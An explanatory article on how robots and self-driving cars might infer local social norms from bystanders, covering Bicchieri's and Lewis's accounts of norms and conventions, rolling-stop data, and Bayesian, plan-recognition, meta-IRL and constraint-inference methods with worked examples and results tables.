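# How deployed robots and vehicles learn the norms of the people around them

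## The newcomer's problem: norms, habits and laws

Norm learning is the problem of working out from evidence what conduct a group of people permits. Engineers can solve part of it in advance for a robot or self-driving car by writing the traffic code into its software or training it on recordings of human behaviour. But rules about who goes first at a junction or where visitors may walk differ between towns and buildings and are often unwritten. The machine must learn these rules where it works, by watching the people who already follow them.

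A self-driving car may come to a four-way stop in an unfamiliar town where the law requires a full stop but drivers routinely slow to a crawl, look both ways and roll through. A news story in The Recorder listed this habit, nicknamed the "California stop", among the odd local customs that human drivers quickly adapt to but that give developers of self-driving cars so much trouble. The car must either break the law by rolling through or make a full stop that the driver behind may not be ready for.

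Rolling stops are an old and well-documented habit. For *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), Johannes Feest observed 391 drivers who met no cross traffic at three intersections in Berkeley, California. Fourteen percent came to a full stop, 62 percent rolled through very slowly, and the remaining quarter slowed slightly or not at all. NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections in Connecticut and found that roughly 24 percent stopped fully and nearly 71 percent rolled through.

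A care robot has no written rules to consult, whereas the car can at least compare what it sees with a statute. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of learning, compares the robot to a new member of staff on the first day in a care home. The new employee has to learn where to walk without disturbing the residents, when someone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. They learn this from what others do and from the occasional reprimand, and colleagues expect them to learn it fairly fast.

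### Regularities, norms and laws

A *regularity* is something most people nearby do, whether or not a norm requires it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives the example of winter coats in Pittsburgh. Everybody wears one and expects others to, and a person without one would cause some puzzlement. But those expectations don't affect the decision to wear a coat, because the cold is reason enough, so a robot that counted coats would find a very dependable regularity but no norm.

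A *norm* is a shared rule that sorts conduct into permitted and not permitted, and that people in a group expect one another to follow. In Bicchieri's account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe they could be penalized for breaking it. If they lose either expectation, they no longer prefer to follow the rule. The test of whether someone is following a social norm is therefore whether they would still do the same thing after learning that others had stopped or that nobody minded, which can't be determined just by watching them. Someone who wears a coat to keep warm would still wear it, while someone who cuts a cake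 into equal slices because that is the rule might take the larger piece.

A *sanction* is a visible response to a violation, such as a horn, a reprimand or a fine. Sanctions are about the best evidence of norms for a machine that cannot observe people's expectations. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour that observable sanctions back up. This definition suits a simulation in which every violation draws an immediate mark, but sanctions provide less evidence outside simulations. Bicchieri points out that some people conform because they fear punishment, while others want to please people or find the expectation reasonable, and that a group may never enforce some of its norms.

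A norm may also not show up in what people do. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. An observer would have seen hardly any favours returned, yet a norm of returning favours explains the night work. Prohibitions are even harder to detect, because when one works, nobody does the forbidden thing, and the watcher cannot tell a ban from a lack of interest. If nobody in the care home walks between the armchairs and the television, there may be a rule against it, or the door may be on the other side. Bicchieri remarks that foreigners learn many such rules only by trial and error, but a heavy machine learning that way could injure frail people.

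A *law* is a rule that a public authority has written down and enforces with formal penalties. It is the easiest of these things for a machine to obtain, because engineers can read it before the machine arrives. But they cannot learn from the text whether people in a given place regard the law as binding on an empty street at seven in the morning.

### Conventions

Some norms exist because people need their actions to match and could match them in more than one way. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis gives the example of several people driving on the same winding two-lane roads. Each driver has little preference for left or right as long as the others choose the same side, but if some keep left and others keep right, everyone is in danger. Lewis calls this a coordination problem. A *convention* is a norm that solves such a problem where a different norm would have worked as well.

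Lewis's own definition is stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives its basic form, in which a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Each person must also prefer that everyone conform if at least all but one do, and would have to prefer that everyone follow some incompatible alternative if at least all but one followed that instead. This last condition reflects the arbitrariness of conventions, since if nearly everyone kept left, each person would want everyone to keep left. All of this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow for exceptions.

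Critics have objected that a convention is a rule, not a pattern of behaviour. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, argues that a person who drives on the right in Britain, falsely believing this to be the British standard, is still a party to the convention of driving with the majority but is getting it wrong. Smit also notes that a sensible person will sometimes break any rule of this kind. A driver may swerve across the centre line to avoid a pothole or an oncoming car on the wrong side. Treating the convention as a rule is more useful for a machine that watches traffic, because it can then look for the cause of each swerve instead of counting it as evidence against keeping left.

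Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, in the sense of rules people hold one another to. Each person knows that the others expect and prefer conformity, so anyone who deviates can expect reproach or distrust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Gilbert replied that conventions need not become norms, since rational agents could in principle keep up a convention without ever blaming anybody. Her objection matters less on the road. As Bicchieri observes, a driver who follows private rules puts other people at risk, so the others want everyone to comply and blame those who do not.

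The "Pittsburgh left" is a convention that conflicts with the law. When the light turns green in southwestern Pennsylvania, the first oncoming driver customarily lets one car turn left before going straight, which The Recorder describes as a courtesy. State law gives priority to the driver going straight. The custom fits Lewis's picture rather well, because both drivers want to get through without a collision, one has to go first, and either order would work if both knew which it was. If a newly arrived car follows the law and sets off at once, another car may turn in front of it because that driver expected it to wait.

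### What the rolling stop leaves undecided

The rolling stop, by contrast, is illegal but a regularity by any measure. It is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because a driver at an empty junction has nobody to coordinate with and saves a few seconds by rolling, no matter what other drivers do. It is harder to tell whether a local norm permits it.

One could argue, as Feest concedes, that the "living law" of Berkeley allowed a slow roll. On that reading, 76 percent of drivers complied at least in part, and only 4 percent went through without slowing. The police do not seem to have been very concerned either, since only 617 of the city's 22,158 citations for moving violations in 1966 involved stop signs. Yet 21 percent of drivers with a passenger made a full stop, compared with 10 percent of those driving alone. Feest took the difference as a sign of social pressure. If rolling were simply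 acceptable, having a passenger should make no difference. But people may also drive more cautiously when somebody else is in the car, and observations of 113 accompanied drivers at three intersections are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A person can also break a rule they endorse. Bicchieri describes people who give in to a strong temptation and violate a norm that they approve of and regularly obey. That chapter opens with the example of a society where bribery is common even though many people condemn it and the law forbids it. A driver may likewise believe that everyone ought to stop, resent the neighbour who does not, and still roll through the same empty junction every morning.

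Circumstances can mislead the observer too. In the Berkeley data, 78 percent of the 72 drivers who met cross traffic stopped fully, compared with 15 percent of the 169 who met none. Floyd Allport's count of 2,114 motorists, published in 1934 and reprinted by Feest, gives almost the same figure for cross traffic, 75.5 percent. A car parked at a busy corner would infer that people obey the stop sign, while a car at a quiet corner would infer that they ignore it. Neither count shows what drivers think is permitted, because cross traffic forces a stop with or without a sign. The same recordings would fit a town whose norm allows rolling through, a town whose norm forbids it but whose drivers do it for convenience, and a town with no norm beyond the statute. Observing ten thousand more cars at the quiet corner would not distinguish between these towns, but a few observations of how other drivers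 react when someone stops completely or rolls past a waiting pedestrian might.

### Learning from people who are not teaching

Much of the older work on robot learning assumes a *demonstrator*, a person who performs a task so that the machine can learn it. A good demonstrator goes slowly, picks instructive cases and avoids mistakes. A *bystander* is a person the machine observes who has their own goals and isn't trying to teach it. Bystanders hurry, get distracted and break rules. They also do many things that no rule governs.

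Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, illustrate the problem with a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country. The visitor sees a diner walk the length of the room to return a tray. There may be a norm of returning trays, or this diner may like doing it. A norm seems less likely when a second diner leaves a tray on the table, but likely again when a third diner scolds the second. The visitor can make progress because everyone in the room shares the same norms, while desires are individual, so watching several people can provide evidence about a single norm.

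When an agent learns a norm matters as well as where it learns it. Training before deployment lets engineers choose the data, test the result and correct it before the public encounters it. Tesla made a choice of this kind when it shipped the rolling stop to its cars, which ended in a recall. *Online adaptation* is a change in the agent's beliefs or conduct after deployment, based on what it observes there. It need not involve retraining. A car may carry a short list of candidate rules and adjust its confidence in each as it watches. But it does so in traffic, usually with no engineer there to check what it learns.

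These methods borrow a few ideas from machine learning and statistics. A *reward* is a number that scores how well things are going for an agent. A vehicle might gain points for reaching its destination, lose some for each minute of delay, and lose many for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring the most reward over time. The designer decides what to score, so the reward will leave out any local driving custom the designer doesn't know about, such as the Pittsburgh left.

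*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers from observed behaviour the goals or costs that would explain it. A driver who always stops at empty junctions may care strongly about avoiding violations, and one who never does may put a high value on time. Usually many different goals or costs would explain the same few actions, so the method relies on assumptions, such as that people act more or less in line with their goals.

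*Bayes' rule* specifies how much a new observation should change a belief. The agent starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to a candidate norm before the observation, and ends with a *posterior*, the probability afterwards. It updates the prior according to how much more likely the observation would be if the norm existed than if it did not. Suppose the cafeteria visitor starts with a prior of 50 percent, and thinks that 80 percent of diners return their trays where there is a norm of doing so and 40 percent where there is none. One returned tray is then twice as likely under the norm, and the posterior rises to about 67 percent. If the next diner leaves without returning a tray, the posterior falls to 40 percent.

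A machine that has to do this on the spot raises three questions. The first is how it can infer the norm from bystanders, and how many observations or sanctions that takes. The second is what its *safe default* should be, meaning the conduct it keeps to until it knows the local norm. The third is whether it should copy a *locally risky convention*, a habit that most locals follow but that raises the expected harm or breaks the law. This phrase stretches Lewis's term "convention" to cover habits that coordinate nothing, like the rolling stop. A car may correctly learn that everyone in town rolls through the stop sign, but someone still has to decide whether it should do the same.

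## Inferring a norm by Bayesian updating

Most Bayesian methods for learning norms rely on norms being shared and desires being individual. A visitor to the care home who walks the long way round to a chair, instead of passing in front of the television, may just like the longer route. But if every visitor does it, a shared rule is the better explanation.

Several people taking the same detour is stronger evidence of a rule than one person taking it several times. Suppose a quarter of people always prefer the long way, and the rest take the short way unless a rule forbids it. The robot starts with a prior of 5 percent for the rule. If it sees the same visitor take the long way three times, that visitor's preference could explain all three trips, so they are only four times as likely with the rule as without it. The posterior is 17 percent. If it instead sees three different visitors take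 the long way once each, all three would have to prefer that route if there were no rule, which has a chance of one in 64. The posterior is then 77 percent.

Restraint is evidence of a norm only if people's own interests don't explain it. Seeing a thousand more people in winter coats in Pittsburgh would not change the posterior, because the cold already explains the coats. People seem to account for other explanations in the same way when they judge one another. In an experiment for *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants saw whether two characters shared something and rated how close the two were. How much the sharing affected their ratings depended on what else could explain it, such as desire or effort.

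### How people tell norms from desires

Tan and Ong modeled their cafeteria example as a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It represents an actor, who either complies with a possible norm or doesn't, and a judge, who sees a violation and either objects or keeps quiet. Each has their own desire about where the tray should end up, but the same norm affects them both.

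They compared three versions of the diagram. In the "fully connected" version, a norm changes what people want and also directly affects what they do. In the "joint effect" version, norms and desires are separate, so people may do what they should while wanting something else. In the "desire mediation" version, a norm affects behaviour only by changing what people want.

To see which version matches ordinary thinking, Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States and told them two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. Some participants estimated the probabilities that the diagrams need, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if a norm existed but Bailey did not want to. About 50 others per story judged how likely the norm and the desires were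 after learning what the characters had done. Tan and Ong then compared these judgments with each diagram's posteriors.

All three versions closely matched participants' judgments. Averaged over both stories, the correlation was 0.94 for the fully connected version, 0.93 for joint effect and 0.91 for desire mediation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Participants thought the norm less likely after a violation and more likely again after the onlooker objected. A diagram with norms but no desires matched poorly, with correlations of 0.38 for the tray story and 0.46 for the littering story. A diagram with desires but no norms reached only 0.77 for the littering story, but its 0.94 for the tray story equaled the fully connected version. The evidence that people need both ideas therefore comes mainly from the littering story.

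The experiment is also a weak test of how newcomers learn. Many participants were certain that the norm existed before anyone in the story acted, so their belief had little room to rise. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where people would have no idea what to expect. Their position would then be closer to that of a newly deployed robot. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue more broadly that people have two intuitive theories of behaviour. One explains individuals by their beliefs and desires, and the other explains constrained behaviour by roles and rules.

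Separating the two kinds of cause is hard in principle for a machine. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of a reward and a constraint can generate exactly the same behaviour. A visitor who keeps away from the television may be obeying a rule or just dislike the noise. The paper's method avoids the problem by assuming that the learner already knows the reward.

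Watching people with different goals helps a robot infer a norm, but identifying the norm exactly requires a wide variety of goals. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats the shared constraint as a cost that every expert keeps below a limit while working on a different task. Identifying that cost is like fixing a plane in a space with *d* dimensions, which takes *d* independent points, so the learner would have to watch experts at a large and diverse set of tasks. By this reasoning, a robot would learn more from a nurse, a cleaner and a visitor crossing the room on different errands than from ten visitors heading for the same chair. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lindner and colleagues avoid this requirement by treating everything outside the range of the observed behaviour as unsafe. The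 learner then stays within the constraint but may do very poorly at new tasks.

### From a rule to a probability

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, apply the idea in a simulated village. The agents live on a grid and earn a reward for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as a river fills with dirt. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

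A norm in this system is a function that takes an agent's history (all the states it has been in and the actions it has taken) and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has broken the norm. The function uses the whole history because some norms set a deadline, and a single moment isn't enough to tell whether an agent has missed it.

Oldenburg and Tan represent norms as either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition consists of a type of action and a condition that must not result from it. For example, an agent may not move to a square that holds apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, if an agent looks like a cleaner and the river is more than 30 percent dirty, the agent must clean the river within 20 steps.

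The learner then calculates how likely each observed action would be if a given norm were in force. To do so, it plans as if it were the other agent. For every action open to that agent, it calculates a value Q, the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less and a penalty for breaking the norm. When an obligation applies, the plan puts meeting it first.

Oldenburg and Tan turn these values into probabilities with a Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^Q. The best action is the most likely, but worse actions still have some chance, so a single violation does not rule out a norm.

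The calculation assumes that the other agents plan in a way that respects the norms and that they know for certain what the norms are. Oldenburg and Tan admit that the second assumption may be false, since others may be newcomers too. But it lets the learner infer the norms without first working out what everyone believes about them.

The 68 candidate norms could form about 300 billion billion sets, too many to check. As a last simplification, the learner therefore updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one that might exist. This is known as a *mean-field approximation*.

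### An update worked by hand

For the rule about the television, suppose the short way across the room is worth one point more than the long way, and breaking a norm loses one point, as in Oldenburg and Tan's experiment. Without a norm, the short way scores 1 and the long way 0, so the chance that someone takes the long way is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. With the norm, the penalty brings the short way's score down to 0 as well, so the chance rises to 0.5. Someone is therefore about 1.86 times as likely to take the long way if the norm exists.

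Oldenburg and Tan give each norm a prior of 5 percent, which is odds of 1 to 19. The robot watches three people cross the room, and all three go round. Each detour multiplies the odds by 1.86, so the probability of the norm rises to 9 percent, then 15, then 25. If the third person had taken the short way, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.5/0.73, or 0.68, leaving the probability at 11 percent. The probability would pass 95 percent, the level at which their learner counts a norm as learned, after ten detours in a row.

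The result depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty for breaking the norm is three points, 88 percent of people would go round when the norm exists, and the same three detours would bring the probability that it exists to 65 percent. The designer has to choose the penalty before knowing how seriously the locals take their rules.

The calculation would also give 25 percent if one person made all three detours. It treats the walkers' rewards as known, so it doesn't account for the possibility that one of them may just prefer the longer route. This matters little in the simulated village, where an apple is worth the same to every agent. In a real care home, a robot would have to estimate each person's desires along with the norm, as in Tan and Ong's diagrams.

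### What the learner picked up in 300 steps

In the main test, one learner joined three experienced agents, one of each type, who were certain of up to five norms. The learner watched them for 300 steps without sanctions to guide it. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times and reported *recall*, the share of the norms in force that the learner came to believe with at least 95 percent confidence, and *precision*, the share of the learner's believed norms that were in force.

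| Steps watched | Precision, one norm | Recall, one norm | Precision, five norms | Recall, five norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

With five norms in force, the learner ended with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.32. It had found about four of the five norms and, by a rough calculation from these averages, had also inferred about nine that did not exist. With only one norm in force, it also inferred about nine false ones. Longer observation improved recall but lowered precision.

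Oldenburg and Tan contrast these 300 steps with the millions that *model-free* methods need. A model-free learner gradually comes to repeat actions that were rewarded, without planning or reasoning about why others act as they do. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) placed 24 such agents in a world of coloured berries. All of them would do well if they planted the same colour, but different groups preferred different colours. By trial and error, the agents settled on shared colours, sometimes against their own preferences.

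In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained model-free agents that could punish one another with a "zapping" beam. Each agent also received a record of who had zapped whom and who had held back, and learned from it to predict what the group would disapprove of. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that cars could share a similar database of horn blasts and use it to adapt to driving customs in different cities.

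The comparison with millions of steps is somewhat uneven, because Köster and colleagues' agents had to discover how their world worked and create a convention where none existed. Oldenburg and Tan's learner started with a good model of its world and a list of candidate norms that included the correct ones, and it observed agents that already shared those norms. Their learner also needs more computation per step.

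The learner could never discover a norm that its designers had left off the list. As Köster and colleagues point out, if a Bayesian learner's prior gives something zero probability, no evidence can change that.

### Three ways to learn the wrong norm

A learner can mistake an obligation that is hard to meet for one that doesn't exist. One of the five norms required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the cleaner kept moving, and the farmer had to chase it and often failed to pay. The learner saw the cleaner going unpaid and concluded that there was probably no such rule. Its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. People don't usually reason this way, since they regard many obligations as binding even when they are hard to meet. A better learner might check whether the farmer was chasing the cleaner.

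*Accidental regularities can look like prohibitions.* The learner sometimes came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty. No agent followed such a rule. The river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept it clean. Oldenburg and Tan call this an "accidentally fulfilled prohibition". The same problem arises in the care home where nobody walks in front of the television because the door is on the other side. The false rule does no harm while the cleaner is working, but if the cleaner left, a learner that obeyed it would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

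When candidate norms overlap, the same behaviour can raise the probability of several at once. The candidates include the cleaner's duty to act at a dirt level of 30 percent, but also at 35, 40 and so on up to 60. A cleaner who always acts at 30 percent never breaks any of the others. A person would see that the first rule makes the rest unnecessary, which statisticians call *explaining away*. The learner cannot do this because it updates each norm without considering the others. Li and colleagues also built the norms in their benchmark as variants of shared structures, so that several would be plausible at once.

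Overlapping rules are probably the least harmful of the three errors, because an agent that cleans at 30 percent also meets the redundant duties without doing anything more. They are also the easiest to prevent. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) replaced the fixed list with a grammar that can generate norms of any length. Each extra clause lowers a norm's prior, so if two versions explain the behaviour equally well, the shorter one has the higher posterior. They then used a random search to look for the norms with the highest posteriors.

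They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to clear blocks from a table while following a hidden rule about where to put them. The search identified the rule, or an equivalent one, when the robot ignored it in at most a quarter of its attempts. Above that, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation. The test covered only one rule, with three trials at each level of disobedience, so the threshold may well differ elsewhere. Still, a learner of this kind would have trouble at Berkeley's quiet stop signs, where most drivers rolled through.

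Some norms apply only to a particular role, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. A rule for cleaners can only be learned from cleaners, and there may be just one. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, six agents with limited lifespans, two in each role, passed their norms on to replacements. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because new agents had so few examples to learn from, and probably also because agents kept changing which norms they followed and abandoned duties halfway.

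People also seem to use evidence to infer whom a norm covers. In the experiment reported in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule among made-up groups. Their judgments about whom the rule covered reflected the statistics of the sample and what they already knew about social categories.

### Comparing the route taken with the routes avoided

An observer can also detect a norm by asking what people could have done instead. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of the field, lists this approach alongside Bayesian ones for identifying a society's norms by observation. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe a version they first presented at a workshop in 2013.

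The observer needs a library of the plans people might follow. Suppose it watches several travellers go from Aberdeen to Paris by way of Amsterdam. A *plan recogniser* infers their goal from their movements, and a planner then generates every other way of reaching it, including a route through London. Passing through Amsterdam becomes a possible obligation because all the travellers did it. Passing through London becomes a possible prohibition because they could have done it and did not. If a later traveller changes planes in London, the observer drops the prohibition for good. If someone gets to Paris without passing through Amsterdam, it drops the obligation.

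Unlike methods that rely on sanctions, this method can learn from people who never break a rule. But in its basic form, it rejects a real norm after a single violation. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose a second version that counts the evidence for and against each norm and accepts the norm if the ratio of for to against is high enough.

The larger weakness is that the method ignores how attractive the avoided routes were. If the flight through London costs twice as much, travellers will avoid it without any rule. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the method can infer false norms because of differences in cost or a small number of observations. The Boltzmann calculation takes cost into account. People would be unlikely to choose an expensive route whether or not a norm forbade it, so its absence is only weak evidence of a norm.

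In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi, Oren et al. (2016) combined plan comparison with Bayes' rule. For each candidate norm, they track the odds that it exists against there being no norms at all. Every observed journey changes these odds twice, once for the route and once for any sanctions along the way.

Sanctions are very informative in their simulation. Observers notice 99 percent of violations and punish 99 percent of those they notice, while unprovoked punishment follows only 1 percent of steps. A sanction immediately after a suspected violation therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by about 98, compared with 1.86 for a detour in the television example. An unpunished violation divides the odds by about 50. Real sanctions are much less reliable. Vinitsky and colleagues note that drivers also sound their horns to warn one another of danger, and most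 people who see a rolling stop probably do nothing.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the methods on journeys through a network of 35 points with seven hidden norms. They calculated precision and recall from plans rather than rules, so that a learner wasn't penalized for inferring two equivalent rules. Precision was the share of the learner's own plans that complied with the real norms, and recall was the share of compliant plans that the learner permitted. When travellers broke the norms 1 percent of the time, the Bayesian learner reached a precision of 65 percent and a recall of 96 percent after 20 journeys. Oren and Meneguzzi's counting method scored zero on both from the fifth journey onwards, because it had inferred so many norms that it rejected acceptable plans.

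Cranefield and colleagues concede that the test somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because they wrote the hidden norms in the form it was designed to find. The 65 percent result is also not reassuring for a machine that works among people. The learner was following the 18 likeliest norms, more than twice the number that existed, and about a third of its plans still broke a real one.

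## Few-shot inverse reinforcement learning and meta-learning

The Bayesian learners above chose among rules that someone had listed in advance or could generate from a grammar. Inverse reinforcement learning needs no such list, but when it has only a few examples, too many reward functions fit them.

Suppose the care robot sees one visitor walk from the door, along the window and behind the armchairs to an empty seat. The visitor may have wanted the seat, enjoyed the daylight or avoided the television. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every route equally good. These explanations lead to different predictions only when the furniture moves or somebody crosses the room on a different errand.

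The usual way to choose among them is *maximum entropy* IRL. It applies the Boltzmann rule to whole routes, so a route's probability is proportional to e^R, where R is the total reward along it. The learner adjusts the reward until its simulated walkers visit each place as often as the real ones do. With only three recorded walks, a neural network can achieve this by giving a high reward to the exact spots where those three people stepped, which doesn't help predict where the next visitor will walk. Designers can prevent this by picking a few relevant features by hand, such as the distance to the goal, but they often don't know in advance what matters in a place that is new to the robot.

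### Learning a good starting point

*Meta-learning* means training on many related tasks so that a new one takes little data. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) applies this to learning reward functions. The reward is a neural network with parameters θ, trained so that a small adjustment to θ is enough to fit any new task.

They split the demonstrations of each training task into two sets. The error L_train(θ) measures how poorly the reward explains the first set. One step of gradient descent, which changes the parameters in the direction that reduces this error fastest, gives new parameters for that task:

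φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

Here α is the size of the step. The method then checks how well φ explains the second set, which played no part in the adjustment, and chooses θ to make the total error over all tasks as small as possible:

minimise over θ: Σ L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ))

The starting point θ need not be a good reward for any task.

In each round of training, the program draws several tasks, computes the adjusted parameters for each, measures the error on the second set, and works backwards through the adjustment to find how to change θ. At test time, it runs only the adjustment, using the few available demonstrations of the new task. Xu and colleagues found that performance kept improving for up to 20 adjustment steps, even when they had trained with one.

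When the model is linear, this procedure is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. The equivalence holds only roughly for a deep network, but it explains why the method can work with little data. The training tasks supply a prior over what people want, so the demonstrations only need to resolve what the prior leaves uncertain.

Xu and colleagues first tested this on overhead maps. Each task used three of 100 possible objects, one as the goal and two as obstacles, and the demonstrator preferred some kinds of terrain to others. After the demonstrations, the researchers rearranged the objects, so a learner that had memorised the path would fail. Their method did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while learning from scratch needed about 20 to do as well.

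In the harder test, the learner saw the rooms of simulated houses from a first-person view. It had to infer from five demonstrations either where to go or which object to carry and where to take it. The table shows its success rates, in percent.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Going, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Going, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
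| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| IRL after ordinary pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Meta-learned start, before adjustment | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| Meta-learned start, after adjustment | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

Meta-learning helped most with carrying tasks, by eight to ten percentage points over IRL from scratch, and made little difference when the task was only to go somewhere. Ordinary pre-training, which finds one reward that works as well as possible across all the tasks, did worse than no pre-training. This suggests that averaging the habits of many towns could prepare a robot or vehicle poorly for a new one, although the experiment involved household errands and no norms.

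### Inferring a hidden context

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called PEMIRL. It gives the reward network an extra input *m*, a short list of numbers that represents the task, instead of adjusting the network for each task. A second network, *q*, estimates *m* from a single demonstration. The training demonstrations are unlabeled, so nobody has to sort them by task first.

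For each value of *m*, the behaviour that the learned reward favours should match the experts' behaviour. It should also be possible to recover *m* from that behaviour, since otherwise the reward network could ignore *m* and learn one average reward for everything. Yu and colleagues combine the two requirements in one quantity to maximise:

−E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] + E[log q(m|τ)]

Here τ is a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions. The experts produce trajectories with probabilities p_E, and agents who follow the learned reward produce them with probabilities p_θ. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and E is an average. In one test, removing the second term lowered the score from −14.1 to −39.2, where zero would be perfect.

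During training, the program repeatedly draws demonstrations, estimates *m* for each, and runs its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) with that *m*. A classifier built from the learned reward is trained to distinguish the policy's actions from the experts'. The program then updates the reward, the policy and *q*. For a new task, it estimates *m* from one demonstration. It can then run the existing policy with that *m*, or use the reward for that *m* to train a new policy.

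Training a new policy on the inferred reward matters when circumstances change. In a simulated maze, Yu and colleagues showed the learner one route to a new goal, then moved the barrier to the other side. Learners that reused their trained policies kept heading for the old gap and scored about −29. A policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, compared with −5.4 for an expert. In another test, they disabled and shortened two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. It still learned to walk in the demonstrated direction, scoring 153 to the expert's 331, while every alternative scored below zero.

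One demonstration was thus enough to identify the goal, but training a new policy to reach it took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million for the damaged robot. Most of those steps would have been needed even with the true reward, for which training took 4 million and 15 million. The walking test also had only two possible tasks, forward and backward, so the demonstration only had to distinguish between them. A robot choosing among dozens of possible rules would need to learn more from each example.

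### Decomposed rewards

Both methods are early ones, and newer work uses PEMIRL as a baseline. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, object that meta-learning for IRL needs an environment for practising every training task. Recordings of robots cleaning many different rooms may exist, but rebuilding all the rooms is impractical. Their learner gets a few demonstrations of the new task and many recordings of related tasks, and can practise only the new one.

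They divide the reward into two parts. A discriminator *d* looks at a demonstration of some task and estimates whether a given action belongs to the same task. It learns this from all the recordings, so it can draw on what related tasks have in common. But it gives little guidance to an agent that has strayed far from anything an expert did. The second part, a proximity function *p*, therefore estimates how many steps away the expert's territory is. The reward for moving from one state to the next is

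d(s_t, a_t) + λ[p(s_t) − p(s_{t+1})]

where s is a state, a is an action and λ sets the weight of the second part. The agent earns something for every step that brings it closer to where an expert would be.

The learner has to estimate these distances itself. It makes *p* as large as it can for the states it visits, but states in the demonstrations must have a value of zero, and no state's value may exceed the next state's by more than the length of a single step. The estimate therefore can't exceed the length of the shortest path the agent has found back to a demonstrated state.

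On nine simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening drawers, this learner succeeded 81.2 percent of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points better than the strongest competitor on each task. PEMIRL succeeded 11.0 percent of the time, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the demands of meta-training within a fixed budget, so the figure is a poor measure of its best performance. The results also varied a good deal. On the door-locking task, the learner's average was 57.6 percent, with a margin of error of almost 32 points. When all methods had 200 demonstrations, its lead over three simpler methods shrank to 15 points, with 85 percent success against 70.

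In block stacking, performance improved when the recordings covered four related tasks instead of two, but covering eight brought no further improvement.

### Learning the constraint instead of the reward

A reward inferred from people's behavior combines what they want with what they think is allowed. A newly deployed robot has its own tasks, so it needs to know which routes are off limits, whether or not it shares the visitor's preference for daylight. Constraint inference tries to learn only these limits.

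In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume the reward is known and look for the prohibitions that would make the observed behaviour most likely. As in maximum entropy IRL, the probability of an allowed route is proportional to e^R, where R is the route's reward, but a forbidden route has probability zero. Forbidding one route makes the remaining ones more likely, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

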